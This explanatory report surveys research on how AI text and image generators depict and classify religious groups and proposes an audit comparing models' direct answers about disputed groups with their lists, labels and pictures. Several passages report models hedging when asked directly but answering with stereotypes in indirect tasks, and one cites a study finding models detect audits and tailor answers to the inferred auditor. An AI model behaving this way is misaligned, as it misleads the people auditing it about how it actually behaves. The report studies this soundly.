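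Some requests force a choice about which groups to include. For example, a poster of Christian churches with their names underneath either includes the Latter-day Saints or omits them. But researchers have mostly studied simpler requests, which reveal more about what a system draws as a typical believer than about whom it leaves out.

### A cross, a kippah, and a white shirt and tie

One recent image study does include a disputed group. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested six image generators with 140 prompts, half in English and half in Korean. Twenty of the prompts were about religion. Each prompt described two people without specifying which one had some trait, such as being unfriendly, so the generator had to assign it. The generators drew each scene as a photo, a storyboard and a four-panel comic, for about 2,400 images in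 all.

The researchers then judged whether each image gave the trait to the person stereotyped as having it. About 26% of photos and 44% of comics from the four commercial systems did. The two open systems scored close to zero, mainly because they were bad at following the prompts.

Park and colleagues also noticed that the generators used the same few symbols for religion in all three formats. A Christian character had a cross, a Jewish character had a kippah (skullcap), and a Mormon character had a white shirt and tie. They describe this as a recurring pattern but don't report how often it occurred.

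The shirt and tie is a stereotype of Latter-day Saints, based on what the church's young male missionaries wear. It is weak evidence that the generators classify Latter-day Saints as non-Christian, because the prompt had already called the character a Mormon and the image needed some sign of that. A cross would have been a poor sign, since Latter-day Saints don't generally wear crosses or put them on their chapels.

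The cross on the Christian character may matter more. If generators routinely use a cross to mark Christians, their pictures of Christians will seldom look like Latter-day Saints, or like Jehovah's Witnesses, who reject the symbol. They will also seldom look like Quakers, whose meeting houses usually have no cross and whose place in Christianity is much less disputed. This pattern would suggest that generators are depicting typical Christians more than applying a doctrinal test.

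Comics could be more informative than photos because they contain words. The caption "A Mormon family moves in next door to a Christian family" (an invented example) would present Mormonism and Christianity as separate religions more clearly than shirts and crosses could. An auditor would have to check that the user hadn't supplied the wording.

### Skull-caps in the operating theatre

Religious symbols can also turn up where they don't fit the scene. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) is a study of how image generators depict marginalised groups in India. It includes a pair of pictures of Indian surgeons in which the Hindu wears a surgical cap and the Muslim wears a religious skull-cap. In another pair, a Muslim bowler for India's cricket team wears a skull-cap and his Hindu teammate doesn't, although Muslims have long bowled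 for India without one.

The likely reason is that generators learn from captioned pictures, and people rarely mention a surgeon's religion in a caption unless it is visible or relevant. The word "Muslim" would then be associated with visible signs of Islam. The cap is also the only way a viewer could tell that the surgeon was Muslim.

People made similar complaints about much older systems. For *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri, Shelby and colleagues held focus groups with 36 people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh well. Pakistani participants objected to the constant veils and headscarves on Muslim women. One noted that in the images for "Political protest in Pakistan", all the men wore the shalwar kameez, a long tunic with loose trousers, and most wore prayer caps. Participants accepted headscarves in pictures of a religious festival such as Eid, but minded seeing them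 in every picture. The groups saw only four images per prompt, so the study is better evidence of what bothered people than of how often it happened.

Both studies are about stereotypes, not disputed membership. A member of a disputed group can fit the stereotype better than an undisputed member. For example, many Ahmadi women wear headscarves, and a picture of one who does would look more typically Muslim than a picture of a bareheaded Sunni cricketer.

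### When the user names no religion

Other studies look at which religion appears in generated images when the prompt doesn't name one. In *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, Porikli and Porikli (2025) generated more than 16,000 images on 160 topics with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux-1, using neutral religious prompts such as "a place of worship". About 83% of the Stable Diffusion images from these prompts showed Christianity. Qadri and colleagues had seen the same tendency two years earlier, when the prompt "A photo of a house of worship" produced American-looking churches.

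Christians are 29% of the world's population, so 83% is far too high to represent the whole world. That figure is less surprising for a system that learned largely from English-language websites, since about nine in ten Americans who have a religion are Christians. Both systems are old, and current ones may behave differently.

The figure shows which religion Stable Diffusion tended to draw, not who counts as a Christian. That question could come up only when people labelled the pictures, for example if they had to decide whether to label a Latter-day Saint temple as Christian.

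Porikli and Porikli also asked image generators for "a religious person". All of Flux-1's pictures and most of Stable Diffusion's showed an old man. The lack of women in Flux-1's pictures doesn't mean that the model classifies women as incapable of religion, and the same caution applies when a disputed group is missing from a set of pictures.

In *Going PLACES* (2026), a study in which people from several countries looked for failures in image generators, the prompt "A religious Indian" produced only Hindu imagery. Participants felt that this erased India's other religions. The more pictures there were, the more surprising this result is. About 80% of Indians are Hindu, so a generator that drew religions in proportion to the population would produce four Hindus in a row 41% of the time, but twenty in a row only about 1% of the time.

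If leaving Muslims out of such pictures implies anything about membership, it is about who counts as a typical Indian, not about who counts as a Muslim.

### Which Hinduism does a picture show?

Even when the user names a religion, the generator may favour one version of it. For *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation*, Das, Kundu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 Hindus in Bangladesh about their experiences with AI. A picture of the god Rama with very white skin upset one man, because the *Ramayana*, the epic about Rama's life, describes him as dark. He also complained that AI usually makes the monkey god Hanuman look angry and ready to fight, whereas the Hanuman he grew up with was wise and compassionate. Sexualised pictures of goddesses, whom Hindus often address as "mother", especially troubled participants.

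These complaints are about how gods look, so they have little to do with who counts as a Hindu. The picture of Rama is also hard to interpret, because the man didn't make it himself, and whoever did may have asked for pale skin.

Another participant asked an AI system to draw people of different castes and got a man in a *pagri*, a kind of turban. The participant had never seen a Brahmin (a member of the priestly caste) wear one in Bangladesh. This is also a stereotype, taken from another part of the Hindu world, and a Bangladeshi Brahmin without a turban is just as Hindu.

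The complaint about Tantra comes closest to a dispute over membership. Tantra is a group of ritual and philosophical traditions, some of them Hindu. One participant said that AI makes it look "almost satanic or hypersexual", with skulls, fire and frightening rituals. A viewer who knew nothing about Tantra could easily take it for devil worship and not realize that some of it is Hindu. Das and colleagues argue that such images help construct a cleaner, more respectable Hinduism.

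That argument is plausible, but the interviews can't show that image generators exclude Tantra from Hinduism. A lurid picture of Tantra shows that the system reproduces a stigma. Showing exclusion would require requesting many scenes of Hindu worship and comparing how often tantric rites and undisputed traditions of similar size appeared. Das and colleagues don't intend their findings to generalise beyond the people they interviewed.

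One participant also complained that AI mostly shows gods in human form and neglects *nirakara* Brahman, the formless ultimate reality. An image generator can hardly avoid this because it has to draw something. A chatbot could explain the idea in a sentence, so the same company's text and image systems might give different impressions of Hinduism even if both use the same criteria for who counts as Hindu.

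### Words the user didn't type

In prompt rewriting, a language model expands the user's request before passing it to the image generator. The added words sometimes determine how a believer is depicted, and the user may never see them.

In *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, Alsudais (2025) asked OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro for pictures of people from 206 countries doing five everyday things. Of the 2,060 images, 28% showed someone in traditional clothing, but the share was 70% for the Middle East and North Africa.

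OpenAI's software returned the rewritten prompts for DALL-E 3. When Alsudais asked for a couple from Saudi Arabia cooking at home, the rewritten prompt described "a Middle-Eastern couple, wearing traditional Saudi Arabian attire". The word "traditional" appeared in 50.3% of the rewritten prompts that produced images with traditional clothing and in 16.6% of the others.

Rewriting is probably only part of the explanation, as the figures for each activity suggest.

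| Activity | Rewritten DALL-E 3 prompts with "traditional" | Images with traditional clothing, both systems |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking at home | 88% | 45% |
| Drinking coffee | 32% | 42% |
| Jogging | 10% | 19% |
| Playing soccer | 4% | 23% |
| Working on a laptop | 1% | 12% |

The word "traditional" was almost three times as common in the cooking prompts as in the coffee prompts, yet traditional clothing was about equally common in the pictures. One reason may be that it often described the food. The Saudi couple, for example, were also preparing "a traditional Saudi dish". About half of the DALL-E 3 images with traditional clothing came from rewritten prompts that didn't contain the word, so the image generator must also have learned the association from other words or from its training pictures.

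Automatic scoring could reinforce this pattern. Alsudais used three programs that rate how well a picture matches its prompt, and all three gave higher average scores to pictures with traditional clothing. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, gave them an average of 80 out of 100, compared with 74 for the others. When he removed the country from the text, GPT-4.1 mini scored the pictures without traditional clothing slightly higher. If a developer used similar scores to choose between pictures of "a Christian", the one with a cross might score higher for the same reason.

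Alsudais didn't test religion, but prompt rewriting could easily affect who is counted as a member of one. Suppose a user asks for "a gathering of Muslims from every branch of Islam" and the language model changes this to "Sunni, Shia and Sufi worshippers" (again an invented example). The new prompt leaves out the Ahmadis before the image generator draws anything. Anyone who can read the rewritten prompt can see the omission, which would be almost impossible to detect in a picture of a crowd. If the company hides the rewritten prompt, a researcher can't tell whether the language model or the image generator caused the omission.

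### Births, weddings and deaths in India

A story can state a character's religion, so readers don't have to infer it from clothes. For *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. Some prompts only asked for a story. Others included the earlier stories and asked for "another" or "a different" one, to test whether this would produce more variety.

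Half of the prompts also asked the model to mention caste, so the researchers used the other 3,600 stories to study religion. Compared with the census, the model over-represented the dominant religious and caste groups. Religions other than Hinduism and Islam appeared so rarely that the researchers combined them into one category. Asking for a different story sometimes reduced the bias, but it remained substantial.

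Seth and colleagues call the pattern winner-take-all, meaning that even a small majority in the training data can displace almost everything else in the stories. But they had no access to GPT-4 Turbo's training data, so they couldn't measure how much larger the majority's share was in the stories than in the data.

Like the pictures of "a religious Indian", these results show who the typical character is. But the researchers also had to make decisions about membership. They coded a story as Muslim if it mentioned a mosque, so an Ahmadi wedding in a mosque would have counted as Muslim. They coded a story as Hindu if it contained mainly Hindu practices, such as *aarti*, a ritual with lamps. Jains perform *aarti* too, so a story about a Jain family could have been counted as Hindu if it didn't name their religion.

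### What religion does a model give an invented person?

In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Wang, Brignac and colleagues asked four models from 2024 to write 200-word descriptions of invented people. Some prompts gave the person's race, sex or generation, and others gave only a first name that suggested it. The model then had to fill in a list of attributes, including religion, for which the options were Christian, Muslim, Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist and unaffiliated.

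To find names that suggested a race, the researchers used an analysis of baby names in New York City. It gives each name a score based on the shares of babies with that name who belong to each of four groups:

neutrality = 1 − (White² + Hispanic² + Black² + Asian²)

A name that only white parents use scores 0, and a name that all four groups use equally scores 0.75. The researchers chose the names with the lowest scores for each group.

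Depending on the model, 72% to 82% of the generated people with "white" names were Jewish, and 40% to 50% of those with "Black" names were Muslim. When the prompt specified that the person was white or Black, GPT-4o mini made all of them Christian.

The choice of names probably explains most of the difference. Names that almost only white New Yorkers give their babies are likely to include many from the city's Orthodox Jewish communities, and the most distinctively Black names may include many from Muslim families with roots in West Africa. Two of the models made some of the people with white names rabbis. The models may therefore have been responding sensibly to particular names, and the figures shouldn't be read as showing how the models portray white or Black people in general.

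The list of options included no disputed groups, so a model could give one as the person's religion only by ignoring the list. When a model went outside the list and wrote "Catholic", the researchers changed it to "Christian". If it had written "Latter-day Saint", they would have had to decide whether to do the same.

Each model wrote a free description before it chose a label, so the two together could still show which groups it implicitly counted as part of a religion. For example, a model that described a woman who had served a Latter-day Saint mission and then chose "Christian" would have counted her church as part of Christianity. Latter-day Saints are 2% of American adults, so if the models had assigned religions in proportion to the population, about 20 of the 1,000 descriptions that each model wrote from common male and female names would have been of Latter-day Saints. Wang and colleagues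 reported only the totals for the six labels, which don't show whether any of the descriptions were of Latter-day Saints.

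## Why might a model's output contradict its stated answer?

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of a model's direct answers about Latter-day Saints or Ahmadis with the lists, labels and pictures it produces. Researchers who made similar comparisons on other subjects, such as rhyme schemes and racial stereotypes, often found that a model's careful answer did not reliably predict its behaviour in another task.

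### Correct definitions, wrong examples

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku and the sunk cost fallacy. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to judge whether examples fitted the concept, to write its own example, and to edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but failed to rhyme when it had to use the scheme, and then correctly answered that its words didn't rhyme.

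The failure rates were 0.55 for judging examples, 0.40 for writing them and 0.40 for editing them, but these numbers are not all on the same scale. Someone who guesses at yes-or-no questions gets half of them wrong, so the researchers doubled the error rate for judging, which makes guessing score 1:

scaled rate = 2 × share of wrong answers

A rate of 0.55 therefore means that about 27.5% of the judgments were wrong. The researchers did not adjust the rates for writing and editing, because guessing would not produce a valid sonnet half the time, so 40% of the written and edited examples failed. Judging had the lowest share of errors, although the published figures make it look like the models' weakest skill.

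A model could likewise define a Christian as anyone who professes faith in Christ, and then file a Latter-day Saint hymn book under "other religions". Researchers couldn't repeat this experiment for that case, because it needs an agreed answer key. Economics PhD students wrote the true and false examples for game theory, and psychologists decided which biases appeared in posts from Reddit. A Baptist theologian and a Pew demographer would write different keys for Latter-day Saints, and more expertise wouldn't settle which one to use.

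### Does a model accept its own examples?

Mancoridis and colleagues also ran a test that needs no answer key. They asked nine models for five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each item to the model that had generated it and asked whether it was an example. The score, again double the share of disagreements, averaged 0.22, so the models' answers conflicted on about 11% of items. GPT-4o scored 0.64 (32%), and o3-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, scored 0.03 (1.5%).

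This test also works for disputed groups because it compares a model's outputs only with each other. An auditor could ask for five Christian churches and five religious groups outside Christianity, then ask separately whether each of the ten is Christian. If the model lists Latter-day Saints as outside Christianity but later answers that they are Christian, its outputs conflict regardless of who is right about the theology.

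When a model contradicts itself about haiku, Mancoridis and colleagues treat this as evidence of a confused concept, because a haiku has one accepted definition. But a model that contradicts itself about Latter-day Saints may have used a doctrinal criterion for the list and self-identification for the question, and many people would defend either. The test also covers only the groups that a model names, so if Latter-day Saints are in neither list, the auditor has no entry to show back to the model.

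The same paper has another test that builds on self-checking, with a failure rate of at least 0.62, but it applies less well to questions of religious membership. It starts from an exam question with a known answer and continues only if the model answers it correctly. It also counts every disagreement between a model's answer and its own later grading as a mistake in one or the other, which is fair for exam questions but not for the question of whether Ahmadis are Muslims.

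Self-checking works best with a specific question. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to check its own responses for bias, and it missed most of the bias they had found. Asking a model "Are Latter-day Saints Christians?" may therefore reveal more than asking "Is this list fair?"

The models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the study on models from 2026. Current models would probably do better on haiku. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, scored 0.04 on the self-check, and Chen and colleagues found that reasoning almost eliminated GPT-5.1's gap between judging words and listing them. But both results concern concepts with clear rules. More reasoning may not make a model consistent about who is a Christian, because it could arrive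 at a different criterion each time.

### Passing direct tests of bias and failing indirect ones

Bai and colleagues began with standard bias tests, which GPT-4 passed easily. A question in one test describes an unemployed Black man and an unemployed white man and asks who didn't work hard enough. GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" on 98% of such questions. The researchers then gave eight models a word association test, in which the model writes one of two labels after each word in a list. In the version about Islam, the words include "wonderful" and "horrible", and the labels are pairs such as "church" and "mosque".

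Scores run from −1 to 1. A model that splits the words evenly scores 0, and one that gives every pleasant word to "church" and every unpleasant word to "mosque" scores 1. Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes, with the most for race and the least for religion. GPT-4 also made biased choices in everyday scenarios, such as inviting Jewish friends to a religious service and Christian friends to a party.

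Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word test on newer models, with and without reasoning, in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*. The table shows the models' scores for the two religious stereotypes, each comparing another religion with Christianity.

| Model | Islam, no reasoning | Islam, reasoning | Judaism, no reasoning | Judaism, reasoning |
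|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, then o3 | 0.83 | −0.08 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.51 | −0.01 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.04 | 0.06 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

A score of 0.83 means GPT-4.1 put roughly nine words in ten on the stereotyped side. Gemini and Llama had almost no religious bias to begin with, so the results don't show that models in general are biased against Islam. The Claude row is better evidence about reasoning than the top row, because it compares one model with its reasoning switched off and on, while the top row compares two different models.

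These tests measure attitudes, and a person can dislike Latter-day Saints while counting them as Christians. But the tests do show that a model that is cautious when asked about a subject directly may not be cautious when the same subject comes up in another form.

### "Prays namaz" instead of "Muslim"

*ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark more relevant to hedging, gave 11 models short scenes about two people, each followed by a question that the scene didn't contain enough information to answer. Some scenes named each person's group, such as "Muslim". Others called them Person A and Person B and gave a cue, such as "Person A prays namaz" (the daily Muslim prayers). The researchers kept only cues that people reliably linked to one group.

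When the scene named the groups, the eight open-weight models (models anyone can download) correctly declined to pick a person 87% of the time. With cues, they declined only 27% of the time. The average bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.31, but that score combines two things:

bias score = share of questions answered × (2 × share of those answers that fit the stereotype − 1)

If a model answered half of the questions, and 61% of its answers fitted the stereotype (invented figures), it would score 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.11. The open-weight models also averaged 0.11 for religion with cues, the second-lowest of the six categories and far below caste at 0.60. That average fell to 0.02 when the researchers included five worked examples in the prompt.

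The formula also allows a rough calculation from the published averages. About 70% of the open-weight models' answers fitted the stereotype when the scene named the groups, and about 71% did when it used cues. So the models' preferences hardly changed, and the higher score came almost entirely from declining less often. (Caste supplies much of the bias in the scenes that named groups, so the close match may be partly a coincidence.)

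GPT-5-mini's loss of caution was even clearer. It declined to answer 89% of the time when the scene named the groups, but only 42% of the time when the scene used cues instead. Vedula and colleagues found that the extra answers were not consistently stereotyped. With a disputed group, a model that behaved this way would hedge when asked directly but take a side elsewhere, and the side might vary.

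The benchmark identifies Muslims by cues such as fasting during Ramadan and believing in the Quran. An Ahmadi would also match these cues, so the benchmark in effect counts Ahmadis as Muslims and can't test how models treat them.

### What could cause a mismatch?

Explaining a mismatch takes more than one fact about the model, because it involves two outputs. Suppose a model gives a hedged answer about Latter-day Saints and then labels their hymn book "other religions". A full explanation has to cover why the model hedged in its answer, why it didn't hedge in the label, and why it chose "other religions" instead of "Christianity". Each of these may have a different cause.

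One possible cause is that developers train models to be careful with sensitive questions, and "Are Ahmadis Muslims?" looks more sensitive than "Make a table of Muslims by country." The results for named groups and cues fit this explanation, as does a result about region in ImplicitBBQ. When a scene named people's regions and contained enough information to answer, several models wrongly chose the anti-stereotypical answer, but they didn't do this with cues. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) similarly found that two open-weight models refused more often when users said they were Black than when they wrote in African American English.

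Apsel and Jones also repeated the word test with neutral words that usually appear near unpleasant words, such as "cause", or near pleasant ones, such as "restore". Reasoning did not reduce these associations, although it had reduced GPT's and Claude's social biases. Developers have no reason to train models to treat "cause" fairly, so Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning may help a model apply the values it learned in training.

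Some evidence suggests that ethnic names alone do not trigger caution. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) used a word association test to study attitudes to a Dutch street language that mixes words from several languages. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.1 were among the most biased of seven models, and naming the language varieties and ethnic groups made the bias stronger. Caution may depend on whether a request looks like a question about a group, and a task that matches words to names does not look like one.

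The instructions in ImplicitBBQ may also exaggerate the effect. In the scenes with cues, the prompt told models to answer from the "background characteristics" as well as the context, which could suggest that they should use those characteristics. Models almost always declined when the characteristic was something like owning a blue folder, but that doesn't rule out an effect from the instructions, because a folder offers no clue to use.

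A model may copy a category from its source, such as the Pakistani census's separate column for Ahmadis, without applying its stated answer. Copying explains better than the other causes why an output includes or excludes a disputed group. The evidence is only circumstantial, since nobody seems to have tested whether changing the source changes how a model classifies such a group.

A library label or a percentage leaves little room for a qualification such as "some Christians disagree". Bai and colleagues found that models refused 20% of requests for decisions about people but none of the word association tests, where the prompt asked only for a list of pairs. GPT-4 was also less biased when it answered yes or no about one person than when it had to divide two roles between two people. The researchers suggest that training may contribute to this, because models learn from human raters who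 choose between pairs of answers.

Vedula and colleagues cut the average bias score by 59% with a prompt that asked for fairness and told models to reply "Unknown" if they lacked information. Because the prompt did both, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the "Unknown" option. Answer format can't explain the original gap in that study, since models had to answer in one word both when the scene named the groups and when it didn't. Format is a stronger explanation for contradictions about disputed groups, because an auditor would be comparing the answer to an open question, which can run to a paragraph, with a short label.

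**Sensitivity to wording.** Two requests may produce different verdicts only because they are worded differently, as some searches about the caliph did. Translation can have the same effect. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (Liang and Mahmoud, 2025) found that GPT-4's accuracy on bias questions about religion was clearly lower in Arabic, Chinese, French and Spanish than in English. This is weak evidence about current models because the study used an old model, 100 questions per topic and machine translation, which may have changed some questions.

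Failed recall is a fifth possible explanation, but only for omissions like those Chen and colleagues found, not for groups filed under the wrong heading. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares recalling a fact to remembering a name, which is harder than picking the name from a list.

### Results that would tell the causes apart

Each cause predicts that a different change to the test will affect the mismatch.

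| Possible cause | Change to the test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Training for caution | Ask the same kinds of question about a harmless borderline case, such as tomatoes | Ahmadis produce more mismatches than tomatoes do |
| Copied categories | Give the model sources that classify the group differently | The verdict changes with the source |
| No room for a hedge | Add the label "disputed", or require a one-word direct answer | The mismatch disappears when both tasks offer the same options |
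| Sensitivity to wording | Rephrase each request several times | Versions of one request differ as much as the direct and indirect tasks do |
| Failed recall | Replace the open list with a checklist | The model ticks a group that it had left out |

A model might well hedge about whether tomatoes are vegetables, then leave them off a list of vegetables. This would resemble a mismatch between its stated answer about Ahmadis and its other output, but training on sensitive subjects couldn't be the cause. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) uses similar borderline cases from Eleanor Rosch's lists from the 1970s, in which the least typical items arguably don't belong to the category at all.

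Suppose a model hedges in 95 of 100 answers to open questions about whether Latter-day Saints are Christians, but labels their hymn book "Christianity" in 90 of 100 runs. When it has to answer the direct question in one word, it answers "yes" 88 times. This would suggest that format caused most of the mismatch, because the model's answers and labels nearly match when it can't hedge in either task. The one-word answers would have to be stable over many runs, since a single answer could be random. OpenAI's 2025 guidance approved an imaginary coin flip for users who insist on a side.

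Adding the label "disputed" would also test whether the model contradicted its stated answer because the original labels gave it no way to hedge. If it chose "disputed" in most runs, that was probably the reason. If it kept choosing "Christianity", the missing option couldn't be the reason, and caution or copying would be more likely.

An auditor could use an invented church to help distinguish labels based on a doctrinal criterion from labels copied from a model's sources. The church would have the beliefs of the Latter-day Saints but a new name, founder and history, so no census or library catalogue would have classified it. Suppose a model files the real church's hymn book under "other religions" and the invented church's under "Christianity". A doctrinal criterion should treat the two churches alike, so the first label probably came from the model's sources. However, the model might still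 associate the invented church with the Latter-day Saints, so the auditor would also need to ask it which real church the invented one resembles.

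## How could an audit test whether direct and indirect answers agree?

No published audit appears to have compared models' direct answers about disputed religious groups with their lists, counts, labels or images. The closest study on religion, by Israelsen and colleagues, measured advice about conversion. The most useful precedent is a study of disputed land.

### A precedent from disputed territories

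Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, tested whether a model's answer about a disputed territory depends on the language of the question. Their dataset, BorderLines, covers 251 territories, with 726 multiple-choice questions in 49 languages. One is Ceuta, a city on the North African coast that Spain governs and Morocco claims. The researchers asked in Spanish, in Arabic and, as a control, in English which of the two countries Ceuta belongs to. In their illustration, a model's answer is "Spain" in Spanish and English but "Morocco" in Arabic.

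Translation alone could have caused such differences, for example by turning "territory" into "land" in one question and "region" in another. To prevent this, Li and colleagues translated a single template into each language and then inserted the place names.

Wikipedia's list of territorial disputes gave one country as the controller of 161 of the territories. For these, the researchers calculated how often a model named the controller when they asked in that country's language, and how often it did so when they asked in a rival claimant's language. Their bias score is the gap between the two rates, as a share of the second:

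bias = (rate in controller's language − rate in rivals' languages) / rate in rivals' languages

A model scores 0 if the language makes no difference. The table shows GPT-4's results under three sets of instructions, all of which required it to pick one country.

| Instructions to GPT-4 | Controller's language | Rivals' languages | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the most likely country | 76.9% | 63.2% | 21.6% |
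| Answer as a UN peacekeeper | 74.6% | 67.7% | 10.2% |
| Answer as a citizen of a claimant country | 80.6% | 60.3% | 33.8% |

The peacekeeper instruction halved the bias, but it also reduced agreement between languages from 65.6% to 56.3% on the 90 territories without a single agreed controller. An auditor who tells a model to be neutral is therefore testing that instruction as well as the model. These results come from a version of GPT-4 released in March 2023, so the method is now more interesting than the numbers.

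In one test, Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to reason from each country's main religion and language. When asked in Arabic about the Golan Heights, which Israel captured from Syria, it chose Syria and cited Arabic and Islam. The researchers noted that this could count as an error, because the Arabs of the Golan are Druze and "Druze is a separate religion from Islam". Many Druze would agree, but others would not, so auditors need to state their criterion for religious membership before they mark any answer as an error.

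BorderLines uses only direct questions. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to the comparison that a religious audit needs, because its ten prompts about Taiwan include both "Is Taiwan a country?" and "What is the capital of Taiwan?" A model could hedge on the first and answer the second as it would for any country. The researchers wrote the Chinese prompts from scratch instead of translating them, which produces more natural questions than a template does but makes it harder to be sure that the questions mean the same thing in both languages.

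### Choosing the groups

For Christianity in the United States, an auditor could test Latter-day Saints as the disputed group, with Presbyterians as the control group and Jews as undisputed non-members. Each group makes up 2% of American adults in Pew's survey, so differences in size shouldn't affect the results. For Islam, the auditor could compare Ahmadis with Ibadis and Baha'is, but the match in size is rougher because estimates of the number of Ahmadis vary widely.

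Including Presbyterians shows how often a list names a church of that size that is undisputedly Christian. Jews are included to check whether the task can exclude anyone. If a model labelled a Jewish prayer book "Christianity" in 40 of 100 runs, its label for a Latter-day Saint hymn book would mean very little.

Groups of the same size can still differ in typicality, and a model may treat Presbyterians as more typical Christians than Latter-day Saints for reasons unrelated to doctrine. Orthodox Christians would make a good second control group because their Christianity is undisputed, yet they are only 1% of American adults and probably not the Christians most Americans picture first. Seventh-day Adventists would be a worse choice because some scholars classify them alongside Latter-day Saints as "alternative" Christians.

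The auditor should choose the groups before seeing any results, because selecting the worst cases afterwards exaggerates the problem. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* surveyed 1,125 Americans about whether they would expect some religious content in answers to 343 questions, then kept the 150 questions on which models fell furthest short of those expectations. That is a sensible way to build a benchmark of hard cases, but it guarantees a larger shortfall than the full set would show. Testing thirty religious groups and reporting only the five with the worst mismatches would have the same effect.

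### Asking the direct questions

An audit needs two versions of the question for each group, an open one, such as "Are Latter-day Saints Christians?", and a forced-choice one that accepts only "yes" or "no", because using only one format can mislead. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) notes that many studies of political bias ask models to agree or disagree with statements, which prevents them from replying that both sides have a point. The model in this study mostly listed several perspectives when given open-ended prompts. The paper suggests that the left-wing lean other studies found may come partly from the format.

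A forced "yes" may also show only that a model tends to agree with whatever it reads. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) guards against this by using opposed pairs of statements. For example, one statement about Crimea is that Russia's historical ties support its claim, and the opposing statement is that Ukraine's recognised borders support Ukraine's. An auditor could ask a model whether it agrees that Latter-day Saints belong to Christianity, and separately whether it agrees that they belong to a different religion. If the model agrees with both, its answers don't show how it classifies Latter-day Saints.

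The auditor should ask the same questions about the control groups, because a model that also hedges about Presbyterians may simply be cautious about religion in general. *Hedging and Non-Affirmation* (2025) makes this kind of comparison for human rights. It covers the peoples of 194 states as well as stateless groups, so readers can see whether a model hedges more about some than others.

Models can also often detect that they are answering a survey. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), researchers asked six models to describe the person most likely to be asking each of 30 political questions. Of 353 usable descriptions, 94% mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar, and 91% cited the multiple-choice format as evidence. A request to label a hymn book looks more like ordinary work. If a model's direct answer about Latter-day Saints differs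 from how it labels their books, the reason might be that it detected a test. Asking the open question in a casual style would help to check this.

### Running the indirect tasks

The table gives one example of each indirect task, with rules for scoring it.

| Task | Example request | Inclusion | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | Name ten Christian denominations in the United States | The group is on the list | The model names the group but says it isn't Christian |
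| Count | Give the number of American Christians, broken down by denomination | The group's members are in the total | The total leaves them out |
| Label | Label this hymn book Christianity, Judaism, Islam or other | "Christianity" | Any other label |
| Image | Draw a poster of American Christian churches, with their names | The group's name is on the poster | The poster shows the group as non-Christian |

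If a group is missing from a list or poster, the auditor records neither inclusion nor exclusion, because the model may have run out of room. When asking for a count, the auditor also asks for a breakdown, because rounding can hide whether the total includes a small group. For the labels, the auditor should use similar books from all three groups and describe them without clues such as "a Christian hymn book".

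Every request should start a new conversation, with any memory feature turned off. If a model has just explained the dispute over Ahmadis, it may add a caveat to the next table it makes, and the audit would miss a mismatch that an ordinary user would see. Unlike the self-consistency test by Mancoridis and colleagues, the audit also covers churches that the model never mentions, because the auditor chooses the groups.

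An auditor should also vary the wording of each request. Israelsen and colleagues varied how certain their simulated user sounded, how attached the user was to the old religion, and whether the family was supportive. None of this changed the results much for the three models and four religious categories they tested. But replacing "gemstone" with "precious stone" had a large effect on the one-word answers described earlier, so an auditor can't assume that wording doesn't matter for lists of churches. Ten wordings with ten runs each would give 100 runs per request.

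Language and web search need separate tests because errors caused by one can look like errors caused by the other. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* reports that six chatbots answering questions about current news averaged 79.3% accuracy in Hindi, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five regional news services. Failure to find relevant sources was one of the two most common kinds of error. If a chatbot described Ahmadis differently in Urdu and English, the cause might be the pages it found in each language. Repeating the test with search turned off would show whether the difference remained. *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025) reports a related test in which GPT-4o was given retrieved documents and asked 20 BorderLines questions, each in English and the languages of two claimants.

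The full design would produce 14,400 outputs for one religion, which is large but manageable. It has twelve requests: six direct questions (an open one and a forced-choice one for each of three groups), three labels, one list, one count and one image. The auditor would run each request 100 times in each of two languages, with search on and off, on three models (12 × 100 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 14,400). An auditor with less money could drop the images first, since they cost more to produce and are the hardest to score.

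### Turning the outputs into scores

The inclusion rate is the share of runs in which the model treats a group as a member:

inclusion rate = runs that include the group / all runs of the task

The inclusion ratio compares this with the rate for the control group:

inclusion ratio = disputed group's inclusion rate / control group's inclusion rate

A ratio of 1 means the model includes both groups equally often. The ratio matters most for lists, which often omit even undisputed groups.

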